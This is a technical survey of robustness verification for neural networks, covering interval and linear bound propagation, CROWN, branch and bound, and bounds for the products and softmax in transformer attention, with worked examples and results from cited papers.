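# Robustness verification for transformers and tree ensembles

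## What a robustness certificate is and how one is computed for a ReLU network

Robustness verification is the attempt to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a model's prediction. A typical question is whether an image classifier assigns the same label to every image that can be made by slightly lightening or darkening the pixels of a given photograph. Researchers took up the question after they found adversarial examples, which are inputs that look almost identical to ordinary ones but that a model misclassifies. The methods matured on networks whose only nonlinear step is the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Transformers (the architecture behind language models) and ensembles of decision trees need other bounds, but most of the vocabulary and several of the ideas carry over from the ReLU case.

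Attacking the model takes less computation, but a failed attack proves little about the model's robustness. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a handwritten eight in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the model's error, for 200 steps from 10 random starting points. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight, but an exhaustive search over the same set of images found one that the network classified as a two.

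### The verification problem

Take an input x₀ that the model classifies correctly. The perturbation set S is the set of inputs over which the prediction must not change, usually all inputs within a distance ε of x₀. The choice of distance matters. Under the ℓ∞ distance every coordinate may move by up to ε independently; under ℓ2 the ordinary straight-line distance is at most ε; under ℓ1 the coordinates share a total budget of ε. The margin against a rival class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival, and the prediction is safe from that rival as long as the margin stays above zero. Verification is therefore a minimisation problem, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, state in essentially this form:

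find the smallest value of margin(x) over all x in S, and check that it is positive.

For a model with ten classes, there are nine such problems for each input. Each can be certified with a positive lower bound on the minimum, without computing the minimum exactly. For example, a lower bound of 0.1 is a certificate because it proves that the margin stays positive on all of S. A lower bound of −0.1 is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive.

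A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample in every case. A verifier that is sound in exact arithmetic can become unsound when implemented, because computers round numbers. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues prevented this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and by adding terms for accumulated error. They noted that Fast-Lin, a competing verifier at the time, did not guarantee soundness under rounding.

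Papers often report two measurements, certified radius and certified accuracy. The certified radius of an input is the largest ε for which a given method finds a certificate. Researchers usually find it by binary search, raising ε after a success and lowering it after a failure. The true safe radius may be larger, so one cannot tell from a small certified radius alone whether the model is fragile or the method is weak. Certified accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier also certifies at a stated ε. Gowal and colleagues report its complement, the verified error rate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, their rate was 67.96% at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, which is a certified accuracy of 32.04%. They count inputs on which their solver ran out of time as errors, so the model's true robust accuracy at that distance may be higher.

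### What NP-hardness rules out

Computing the minimum exactly is NP-hard even for a simple ReLU network, a result Shi and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues (2017). NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. "Does S contain an input whose margin is zero or less?" is such a question, because the input is the proof. A problem is NP-hard if every question in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for exact verification would therefore make every question in NP solvable in polynomial time, so none exists unless P = NP, which remains an open question.

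This does not show that exact verification needs exponential time. Such claims usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time 2^(cn) on n variables, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 by publishing an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. He adds that lower bounds derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true, and that the algorithm does not cover NP problems in general. Nothing changes for anyone running a verifier in practice, because the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

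Exact verification can take too long to be practical. Reluplex, one of the first complete verifiers, could take several hours to verify one input to a network with 300 neurons, according to *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018). Most work has therefore gone into relaxations, which are simpler functions or sets guaranteed to enclose the exact ones.

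### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation works through the network layer by layer, keeping only a lower and an upper bound on each quantity. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre μ and half-widths r. If the layer multiplies by a matrix W and adds a vector b, its outputs lie in a box with centre Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. ReLU's output never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the two ends of the new interval. According to Gowal and colleagues, the method takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

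The drawback is that intervals don't record how quantities depend on each other. Suppose the correct class scores 2 + h and the rival scores 1 + h, where the hidden value h lies between 0 and 3. The margin is always 1. But the separate intervals for the two scores are [2, 5] and [1, 4], and subtracting the rival's highest score from the correct class's lowest gives a lower bound of −2. Subtracting the scores before bounding them avoids this problem here, which is why Gowal and colleagues merge the last linear layer with the margin before they compute any bounds.

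Further down in the network the same loss has no such cure. Consider a model with a single input x, with x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, and the margin

m(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x, for x in [−1, 1].

For x in [−1, 1], a feedforward network with two hidden neurons can compute the margin 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x, because x equals ReLU(x + 1) − 1 on this range. For positive x the last two terms cancel and the margin is 0.5. For negative x the margin is 0.5 − x, which is larger. The minimum is therefore 0.5, and the prediction is safe. Interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x) within [0, 1] and −x within [−1, 1], which gives a lower bound of 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5 and so no certificate. The bound is too low because it combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x to be zero or negative, with −x = −1, which requires x to be 1.

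Such bounds are weak on an arbitrary network, but training can tighten them. Gowal and colleagues added the interval bound to the training objective and raised ε gradually from zero, so that training adjusted the weights until the bound was tight. On the MNIST handwritten digits, this cut the verified error rate at ε = 0.3 from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. The method is little help for verifying a model that has already been trained.

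### Linear bounds and backward substitution

Linear bound propagation bounds each quantity above and below by linear functions of earlier quantities, which preserves part of their shared dependence on the input. CROWN, the version published by Zhang and colleagues, is the usual starting point.

Let z be the number that enters a ReLU, and suppose that l ≤ z ≤ u over the perturbation set. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU simply outputs z. If u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. In both cases it is linear and no relaxation is necessary. The trouble comes from unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, and for these CROWN uses two lines:

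αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with any slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the chord that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph is convex, so it lies on or below the chord. The lower line, αz, passes through the origin. It is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative, so every α in the range gives a valid lower bound. The choice of α affects only how tight the bound is.

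The verifier then works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs plus a constant. It replaces each output with a linear bound that never increases the sum, so that the result is still a valid lower bound. This means using the lower line for outputs with positive coefficients and the upper chord for outputs with negative coefficients, since a larger output there makes the margin smaller. The result is a linear function of the inputs to those ReLUs, which are themselves linear functions of the layer below. The verifier substitutes these functions, collects the coefficients and repeats the procedure down to the input. Collecting coefficients gives the method its advantage over interval bounds, because terms in the same variable can cancel before the verifier takes their worst-case values.

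At the end stands an inequality margin(x) ≥ a·x + c, with a vector of coefficients a and a constant c. Its minimum over the perturbation set has a closed form:

a·x₀ + c − ε × (dual norm of a).

Under ℓ∞, an adversary can move every coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Under ℓ2, the most harmful move points directly opposite the coefficient vector a, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of a. Under ℓ1, the most harmful move changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute coefficient, and the dual norm is that absolute value. In general, the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and by Hölder's inequality no perturbation of size at most ε can do more damage than ε times the dual norm of a.

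Each neuron's chord depends on its bounds l and u. CROWN computes these by treating each neuron in turn as the output, starting from the first layer. With m layers of n neurons, the total computation grows as m²n³. Approximation error in early layers widens the intervals in later layers, which makes the chords there looser.

In the running example ReLU(x) has the coefficient +1, so the lower line αx takes its place:

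m(x) ≥ 0.5 + αx − x = 0.5 − (1 − α)x.

The centre is 0, ε is 1 and the only coefficient has size 1 − α, so the bound is 0.5 − (1 − α) = α − 0.5. This is −0.5 at α = 0, no better than the interval bound, and rises to the exact minimum of 0.5 at α = 1.

### Choosing the slopes

Fast-Lin, the predecessor of CROWN, made the lower line parallel to the chord, with slope u/(u − l). In the example, that slope is 0.5 and the bound is exactly 0, just too low for a certificate. Zhang and colleagues instead set α = 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. In the example, this means α = 1, which gives a certificate. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, their rule raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and increased the time per image from about 9 to 17 seconds.

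The rule depends only on l and u, but the best slope also depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron. If the margin is instead 0.5 + ReLU(x) on the same interval, l and u are unchanged, so the rule again gives α = 1, and the bound is now −0.5. Setting α = 0 would have given the exact minimum of 0.5.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore tune the slopes by gradient ascent on the lower bound. In the first example the bound is α − 0.5, so the ascent raises the slope α to its limit of 1. In the altered example the bound is 0.5 − α, so the ascent lowers α to 0. Every slope tried along the way gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any step.

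If l and u stay fixed, tuning the slopes can at best match the bound from a linear program that encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle, with the lines 0 and z below and the chord above. Xu and colleagues get past this limit by also tuning the slopes that determine l and u, which the linear program takes as given. Their calculation also runs on graphics processors, where linear programming solvers do poorly.

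### Branch and bound

In some cases, no choice of slope closes the gap between the relaxed lower bound and the true minimum. The margin 0.25 + ½ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) is 0.25 for every x in [−1, 1], because the two ReLU terms cancel. A relaxation treats the two neurons separately. It replaces ½ReLU(2x) with αx and ReLU(x) with its chord, (x + 1)/2, so the lower bound is −0.25 + (α − 0.5)x. The minimum of this bound over the interval is largest at α = 0.5, where it is −0.25.

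Branch and bound handles such cases by splitting the problem, bounding each part, and splitting again those parts that stay undecided. Cut the interval at x = 0. On the right both ReLUs are linear and cancel exactly; on the left both are zero. The bound is 0.25 on each side, so it holds for the whole interval. The same cut settles the first example even without tuned slopes: the margin is exactly 0.5 on the right and 0.5 − x on the left, and neither half needs a relaxation. (Plain intervals would still fail on the right half. They would put ReLU(x) in [0, 1] and −x in [−1, 0], and end up at −0.5 again.)

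The verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input z is non-negative and one where z is negative. The smallest lower bound among the cases is a lower bound for the original problem. The search stops when this bound is positive or when a case yields a counterexample. With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2^k combinations, so the choice of which neuron to split first greatly affects how long the search takes. A common heuristic estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate.

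Xu and colleagues showed that a verifier can be incomplete even with a sound bound and enough splitting. After several splits, the conditions may contradict one another and describe a region that contains no input. Linear bound propagation alone can return a negative bound for such a region even when there is nothing left to split. Their verifier uses a linear programming solver to check for empty regions, but only when necessary, and ran about 30 times faster than a basic version that used linear programming throughout.

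*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) includes the split conditions in the bound itself. A split on a hidden neuron generally cuts the perturbation set at an angle, so the dual-norm step cannot simply switch to a smaller box. Instead, the method adds each split condition to the expression being minimised, scaled by a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the left half of the running example, the margin is 0.5 − x and the condition is x < 0. Minimising the margin over the full interval [−1, 1] would give −0.5. Adding βx helps because this term is never positive on the left half, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the margin there. With β = 1 the new expression is 0.5 − x + x = 0.5 everywhere, so minimising over the full interval gives 0.5. Gradient ascent can tune β along with the slopes. On benchmarks for complete verification, the method was up to three orders of magnitude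 faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

This combination is still standard. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes case splitting with bound propagation as the approach of most modern verifiers. α,β-CROWN, which grew out of the work above, placed first of seven ranked tools in the 2025 verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The competition's scoring suggests how seriously the field takes soundness, since a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

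### Attention and trees

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, for instance one for each word of a sentence. Each self-attention layer uses three learned matrices to turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The attention score of position i for position j is the dot product of query i and key j, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. The softmax turns the scores of position i into positive weights that add up to 1, by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of those exponentials. The output at position i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

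A decision tree sends an input left or right at each internal node by comparing one feature with a threshold, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a number or a class. A random forest trains many trees on random variations of the data and averages their outputs or takes a vote. A gradient boosted ensemble adds trees one at a time, fitting each to correct the remaining errors of the earlier trees, and predicts with the sum of their leaf values.

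The ReLU method assumes that each nonlinear step takes a single number as input, so that two lines can enclose it over an interval. This does not hold for attention, where scores multiply queries by keys when both are uncertain, and each softmax weight depends on all the scores in its row. For trees, the relaxation need not tighten as the perturbation set shrinks, as it does for a ReLU. Over an interval from −r to r, the chord of a ReLU is at most r/2 above the function, so the gap vanishes with r. But a tree's output jumps at a threshold, and two lines that enclose the jump must be at least its full height apart there, however small the interval. A tree's gradient is also zero wherever it exists, so gradient-based attacks cannot use it. However, each tree is constant on the box of inputs that reach a given leaf, so the hard part of verifying an ensemble is working out which leaves of different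 trees a single input can reach together.

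## Bounding the product of two uncertain quantities in attention

An attention score is a scaled sum of products of query entries and their matching key entries. In a feedforward network, every multiplication involves a fixed weight, so the result is linear in the uncertain quantity. In attention, a change to the input can change both the query and the key, which Shi and colleagues call cross-nonlinearity. The same problem occurs at the end of the layer, where uncertain attention weights multiply uncertain values.

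The graph of xy is a saddle. It curves upwards as x² along the line x = y and downwards as −x² along x = −y. The chord bound for ReLU relies on convexity, but a saddle is neither convex nor concave. Splitting the input range can make a ReLU linear on each piece, but xy has no flat pieces, so splitting a rectangle of x and y values only gives smaller rectangles, each with a saddle over it.

If either factor is fixed, the product is linear in the other, so its highest and lowest values over a rectangle occur at the corners. For x in [−1, 2] and y in [1, 3], the corner products are −1, −3, 2 and 6, so xy lies in [−3, 6]. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) describes this interval rule as a simple fallback for bounding attention scores, and uses limits from CROWN in its experiments. CROWN requires linear bounds, which for a product of two variables are planes.

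### Four planes around the saddle

Suppose that x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d]. Then x − a and y − c are both at least zero, and so is their product:

(x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0, which rearranges to xy ≥ cx + ay − ac.

The other three pairs of distances to the edges work the same way:

- (b − x)(d − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ dx + by − bd.
- (x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ dx + ay − ad.
- (b − x)(y − c) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ cx + by − bc.

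For x in [−1, 2] and y in [1, 3], the lower planes for the product xy are x − y + 1 and 3x + 2y − 6, and the upper planes are 3x − y + 3 and x + 2y − 2. At the centre of the rectangle, (0.5, 2), the product is 1. Both lower planes equal −0.5 there and both upper planes equal 2.5, so each plane differs from the product by 1.5.

The derivation also shows where each plane is tight. The gap between xy and x − y + 1 is (x + 1)(y − 1), which is zero along the edges x = −1 and y = 1 and grows to 6 at the opposite corner, (2, 3). The plane 3x + 2y − 6 is exact along the other two edges, x = 2 and y = 3, and its gap grows to 6 at (−1, 1), where the first plane is exact.

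The four inequalities form the McCormick relaxation, a standard tool in optimisation. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) notes that they are exact for a single product on a box, meaning that no convex set encloses the graph of the product more tightly. But linear bound propagation can keep only one lower and one upper plane for each product. Keeping both lower planes would double the number of combinations with every product, and a layer whose heads have 256 query entries between them computes 20 × 20 × 256 = 102,400 products for the scores of a 20-word sentence.

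### The plane with the smallest average gap

Shi and colleagues compared planes by how close they lie to the product on average over the rectangle. The average of a plane over a rectangle is its value at the centre, so the best lower plane is the highest one there. In the example, the product is −3 at the corner (−1, 3) and 2 at the corner (2, 1), and a lower plane cannot exceed these values. The centre is halfway between the two corners, so no lower plane can exceed (−3 + 2)/2 = −0.5 there. Both McCormick planes reach this limit.

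Shi and colleagues reached the same result by a longer derivation, with a separate case for each edge that the plane might touch. They noticed the tie and adopted one of the two solutions. In the example, their lower bound is x − y + 1 and their upper bound is 3x − y + 3. The resulting closed formula takes constant time per product, and their verifier applies it to every product, regardless of how the rest of the network uses the result.

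### Why the smallest average gap can give a poor proof

The average weights every point of the rectangle equally, but queries and keys come from the same input and may reach only a small part of the rectangle. For example, if a query entry q and a key entry k both equal the same input t in [−1, 1], their product is t², whose minimum is 0. The lower planes on this square are −q − k − 1 and q + k − 1, which become −2t − 1 and 2t − 1 when we substitute t. Each has a minimum of −3 over the interval, which is looser than the bound of −1 from interval arithmetic.

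Averaging the two planes cancels the terms in q and k and leaves the constant −1, which is a valid lower bound because the average of two valid lower bounds is always valid. All three planes have the same average gap. If all 64 entries of a query and key behaved like this, the true minimum of the score, after division by √64, would be 0. The fixed planes would give a lower bound of −24, and the averaged planes would give −8.

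The average is not always the best choice either. Suppose the margin contains qk + 2t, which equals t² + 2t and has a minimum of −1 at t = −1. The plane −q − k − 1 now gives −2t − 1 + 2t = −1, which is exact. The averaged plane gives 2t − 1, with a minimum of −3, and the plane q + k − 1 gives 4t − 1, with a minimum of −5. The best choice depends on the terms the plane is later combined with, as it does for the slope of a ReLU's lower line.

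Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the general version of this argument in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. A proof succeeds or fails at the input with the smallest margin, so only the gap at that input matters. That input isn't known in advance, so they leave the planes adjustable and tune them by gradient descent for each verification problem.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, had already pointed out that the fixed planes are optimal only for each multiplication on its own, and had made them tunable by mixing the two solutions. Their method is part of the α,β-CROWN verifier. The two papers of 2026 compare tuned planes directly with fixed ones on text classifiers.

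### Tangents and interpolated planes

Huang and colleagues propose two families of adjustable planes. Both are easiest to understand on the square where q and k lie in [−1, 1]. Any other rectangle reduces to this one by shifting and rescaling, since a shift only adds linear terms, which a plane can match exactly.

The first family starts from a curved bound:

qk ≥ (q + k)²/2 − 1.

Expanding the right side gives qk + (q² + k²)/2 − 1, and neither square exceeds 1, so the bound holds. It is convex and meets the saddle at all four corners. Huang and colleagues prove that no other convex quadratic lower bound has a smaller average gap. The gap is 2/3 on this square, against 1 for the best planes. Because the bound is convex, every tangent plane lies below it and therefore below the product. At a point where q + k = s, the tangent is

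s(q + k) − s²/2 − 1,

and the verifier can tune the tangent point.

The second family interpolates between the two McCormick planes:

α(q + k) − 1, with α between −1 and 1.

The lower bound is the fixed plane from 2020 at α = −1, the alternative plane at α = 1, and their average at α = 0, which is also the tangent at the centre. Upper bounds work the same way, with their own parameter.

The curved bound is closer to the product than any plane, but the advantage disappears once the verifier replaces the curve with a tangent. For s between −1 and 1, the interpolated plane with α = s is higher than the tangent by s²/2 everywhere. For s between 1 and 2, the plane with α = 1 is at least as high as the tangent on the whole square, and by symmetry the same is true of the plane with α = −1 for s between −2 and −1. So for any tangent, some interpolated plane is at least as good over the rectangle.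 The tangents also do not include the fixed planes, so they can do worse than the 2020 method even with perfect tuning.

Huang and colleagues tested both on transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative, with one to three layers and four attention heads. One set of models was trained on Yelp business reviews and the other on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains sentences from film reviews. The perturbation set in each test contained every shift of at most ε in one token's embedding, the vector that represents a word or part of a word. Twenty sentences from each dataset gave 60 combinations of sentence and position for Yelp and 50 for SST. The table gives the average certified radius under the ℓ2 distance. The last column counts the cases where interpolated planes alone gave the largest radius.

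| Data, layers | Fixed planes | Tangents | Interpolated planes | Interpolated planes best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 31 of 60 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 56 of 60 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 58 of 60 |
| SST, 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 17 of 50 |
| SST, 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 45 of 50 |
| SST, 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 44 of 50 |

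Interpolation gives consistent but modest gains, about 9% for three layers on Yelp and 3% on SST. The gain is only half a percent on the single-layer SST model, partly because the first layer has few products of two uncertain factors. When one token is perturbed, only the query and key at its own position change, so each head has a single score in which both factors are uncertain. In every other score at least one factor is known, so the rectangle shrinks to a line or a point and the planes are exact. The products of weights and values are uncertain at more positions. From the second layer on, as Huang and colleagues point out, the perturbation has spread to every position.

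They also measured the width of the intervals each method computes inside a three-layer network, at a fixed ℓ2 distance of 0.3. Tuning narrowed the intervals, and its advantage grew in later layers. This would be expected if errors compound, because a narrower interval for a query or key means a smaller rectangle for the next product.

On three-layer networks, checking one perturbation size took up to 100 seconds with tuned planes, compared with at most 21 seconds with fixed planes. Each binary search needed about 15 such checks.

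### Writing the choice of plane as a ReLU

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrive at tunable planes from a different direction. Call the two lower planes L₁ and L₂, with L₁ the one from 2020. The tightest lower bound at each point is the larger of the two, and a ReLU can express that choice:

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

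If L₂ is larger, the ReLU adds the difference and the result is L₂. Otherwise it adds nothing. The expression is not linear, but verifiers already know how to enclose a ReLU. Replacing ReLU(z) with its lower line αz, for any α between 0 and 1, gives

L₁ + α(L₂ − L₁) = (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂.

The tightest bound from the upper planes is U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂). Because the ReLU is subtracted, replacing it with a lower line again gives a valid upper bound, so the method never needs the chord.

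This is the same family of planes that Huang and colleagues obtain by interpolation. On the square, L₁ is −(q + k) − 1 and L₂ is (q + k) − 1, so the mixture is

(2α − 1)(q + k) − 1.

As the slope α runs from 0 to 1, the coefficient 2α − 1 runs from −1 to 1, the same range as Huang and colleagues' parameter. The upper planes match under the same conversion. The ReLU form adds a link to existing work on choosing slopes, and Liu and colleagues use two methods from that work in their verifier, BuFFeT.

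The quicker version of BuFFeT applies the area rule for ReLUs, with slope 1 if the input range extends further above zero than below and slope 0 if it extends further below. It is hard to see how this rule could choose well between planes, because on any rectangle the difference L₂ − L₁ ranges from minus the rectangle's area to plus its area. In the example with x in [−1, 2] and y in [1, 3], the difference is 2x + 3y − 7, which ranges from −6 to 6. Liu and colleagues' formula for the ends of this range therefore produces a tie for every product. The rule's choices in practice must come from rounding or from some detail of the implementation.

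The slower version tunes every slope with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and stops as soon as the lower bound on the margin is positive.

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with the fixed planes on 10 models: transformers with one, two, three and six layers, and the four-layer TinyBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT, each trained once on SST and once on Yelp. They ran 140 tasks per model, each perturbing one word's embedding under the ℓ1 distance. With one layer, the three methods performed about equally on SST, and BuFFeT was marginally ahead on Yelp. With six layers, the rule certified radii up to 1.8 times those of the fixed planes, and tuning reached up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times. These are best cases rather than averages, so they do not conflict with the single-digit percentages that Huang and colleagues found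 on shallower models.

The rule took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the fixed planes, and tuning took 34 to 97 times as long. For the six-layer SST model, tuning raised the average time to find a certified radius from 11 seconds to 974 seconds, or about 16 minutes.

### Where tuning did worse

The interpolated family contains the fixed planes, so its best member can never give a worse bound, but the interpolated planes used in the experiments sometimes did. On the single-layer SST model under the ℓ1 distance, the fixed planes alone gave the largest radius in 22 of Huang and colleagues' 50 cases, and the interpolated planes in 21. Tuned BuFFeT did worse than the fixed planes on one task, with the three-layer Yelp model, and the rule did worse on a few tasks with the six-layer Yelp model and with TinyBERT.

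For the tuned methods, the cause is the search. The planes in one layer determine the intervals for the queries and keys of the next, and those intervals determine that layer's planes, so the final bound is not a concave function of the parameters and gradient ascent can stall. The starting point also matters, and BuFFeT begins with random slopes. In one Yelp problem that Liu and colleagues traced, the bound on the margin began below zero, became positive after about 100 steps and took about 600 to exceed the bound from the fixed planes. In another problem, the fixed planes gave a negative bound, and tuning produced a positive one after about 800 steps.

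Huang and colleagues start at α ≈ −0.96, close to the fixed planes, but their parametrisation can't reach −1, only approach it. A simple safeguard would be to also compute the bound with the fixed planes and keep the tighter one, since both are sound. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the fixed planes as future work.

### What better planes cannot recover

In the example with q = k = t, even the best α leaves a gap between the bound and the true minimum. The interpolated plane becomes 2αt − 1, whose minimum is −1 − 2|α|, so the best bound is −1, while the true minimum is 0. Keeping both McCormick planes would not help, because both equal −1 at t = 0. Splitting the interval at t = 0 closes the gap. On the right half, q and k both lie in [0, 1], and the inequality (q − 0)(k − 0) ≥ 0 gives the exact minimum. The left half works the same way.

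Tuning alone can leave most of the harder images undecided. Shi, Jin and colleagues studied four small vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, trained on CIFAR-10. They kept only images that plain CROWN could not certify and an attack could not break at an ℓ∞ distance of 1/255. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN certified 1 of 67, 3 of 92, 11 of 72 and 7 of 69 of these images on the four models.

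The products are only one source of error in attention. In a small comparison on the three-layer SST model at a fixed perturbation size, Liu and colleagues found that tuning the planes raised the lower bound on the margin by an average of 0.46%. Tightening the softmax bound raised it by 1.18%, and doing both raised it by 1.61%.

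## Bounding the softmax

The softmax weights of one position are

p_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)),

where s_1 to s_K are its attention scores. Raising s_j increases p_j and lowers all the other weights, because they add up to 1. The function is neither convex nor concave, so a chord on one side and a tangent on the other won't enclose it.

If three scores each lie between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.69), their exponentials lie between 1 and 2. A softmax weight is smallest when its own exponential is 1 and the other two are 2, which gives 1/5 = 0.2. It is largest in the opposite case, at 2/4 = 0.5. If the rest of the network turns these weights into a contribution of p_3 − p_1 to the margin, the separate intervals give a lower bound of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. No input reaches this value, because p_1 is 0.5 only when the other two exponentials are 1, and then p_3 is 0.25.

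Requiring the weights to sum to 1 sometimes corrects this kind of error. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the intervals [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Judged separately, the first two weights could tie at 0.5. But the three lower bounds add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest. The constraint doesn't help in the running example, because p_1 = 0.5, p_2 = 0.3 and p_3 = 0.2 also add up to 1.

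### Enclosing one step at a time

Shi and colleagues split the softmax into four operations that linear bound propagation can handle: exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product.

1. **Exponentials.** Each is a convex function of one score, so a chord bounds it from above and a tangent from below. In the example, the tangent parallel to the chord starts at 0.91, although the exponential is never below 1.
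2. **Sum.** Addition is linear and causes no new error, but the errors of the K exponentials add up. The range of the sum becomes [2.74, 6] instead of [3, 6].
3. **Reciprocal.** This is convex too, so a chord and a tangent work again. But the chord now has to span the widened range, which makes it looser than it needs to be.
4. **Product.** The weight is the exponential of its own score times the reciprocal of the sum, and the planes for products enclose this as if the two factors were independent. They aren't, because the same score appears in both. Even with exact ranges for the factors, the product can reach 2 × 1/3 = 0.67, while the true maximum is 0.5.

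A rearrangement that Bonaert and colleagues used in 2021 removes the last step. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(s_1) gives

p_1 = 1/D, where D = 1 + exp(s_2 − s_1) + exp(s_3 − s_1).

Each difference lies between −ln 2 and ln 2, so D lies between 2 and 5, which gives the correct range of 0.2 to 0.5. The linear bounds are still loose because, over this wider interval, the tangent to each exponential falls to 0.25 at the left end, where the exponential is 0.5. The lower bound on D is then 1.49 instead of 2, and the chord for the reciprocal starts at 1/1.49, which is 0.67 again.

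### Curved bounds and their tangent planes

In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) put off linearising the softmax for as long as possible. They looked for convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds because a convex optimiser can use these directly and their tangent planes are valid linear bounds.

Their first pair of bounds uses the formula p_1 = 1/D. The upper bound replaces only the reciprocal with a chord, because D is already convex in the scores. In the example, this gives p_1 ≤ 0.7 − 0.1D. The lower bound keeps the reciprocal and replaces each exponential inside D with a chord.

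The second pair starts from the logarithm of the weight:

log p_1 = s_1 − log(exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)).

The last term, the log-sum-exp function, is convex, so log p_1 is concave. The upper bound keeps log p_1 exact and uses a single chord for the final step, from log p_1 back to p_1. For the lower bound, chords replace the exponentials in the denominator of the softmax, but the numerator stays exact:

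p_1 ≥ exp(s_1) / (chord_1 + … + chord_K).

This is convex, as required, because its logarithm is a linear function minus the logarithm of another linear function.

Bound propagation needs planes, so Wei and colleagues use the tangent planes at the centre of the score box, the set of score vectors in which each score lies between its own lower and upper limits. Unlike the earlier method, theirs linearises once, at the end, instead of at every step. The table compares the methods on the running example, where all three weights are 0.333 at the centre. The last column gives the minimum over the box after combining the lower plane for p_3 with the upper plane for p_1.

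| Planes | Lower bound on p_1 at the centre | Upper bound on p_1 at the centre | Lower bound on p_3 − p_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines at every step, using 1/D | 0.263 | 0.469 | −0.51 |
| Tangents to the reciprocal bounds | 0.286 | 0.400 | −0.31 |
| Tangents to the log-sum-exp bounds | 0.314 | 0.367 | −0.28 |

Only the last row beats the −0.3 from separate intervals. With planes, though, terms can still cancel when the verifier substitutes earlier layers.

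Wei and colleagues prove that the reciprocal bounds are at least as tight as the step-by-step lines everywhere, and that the log-sum-exp upper bound is at least as tight as the reciprocal one. For two scores, they also prove that the log-sum-exp lower bound is at least as tight as the reciprocal one, but with more scores the reciprocal bound is sometimes tighter. They give a second log-sum-exp lower bound, which measures every score relative to the one with the highest midpoint. In their synthetic tests, this second bound did better when the largest weight was above about 0.9, and the first did better when it was below about 0.8.

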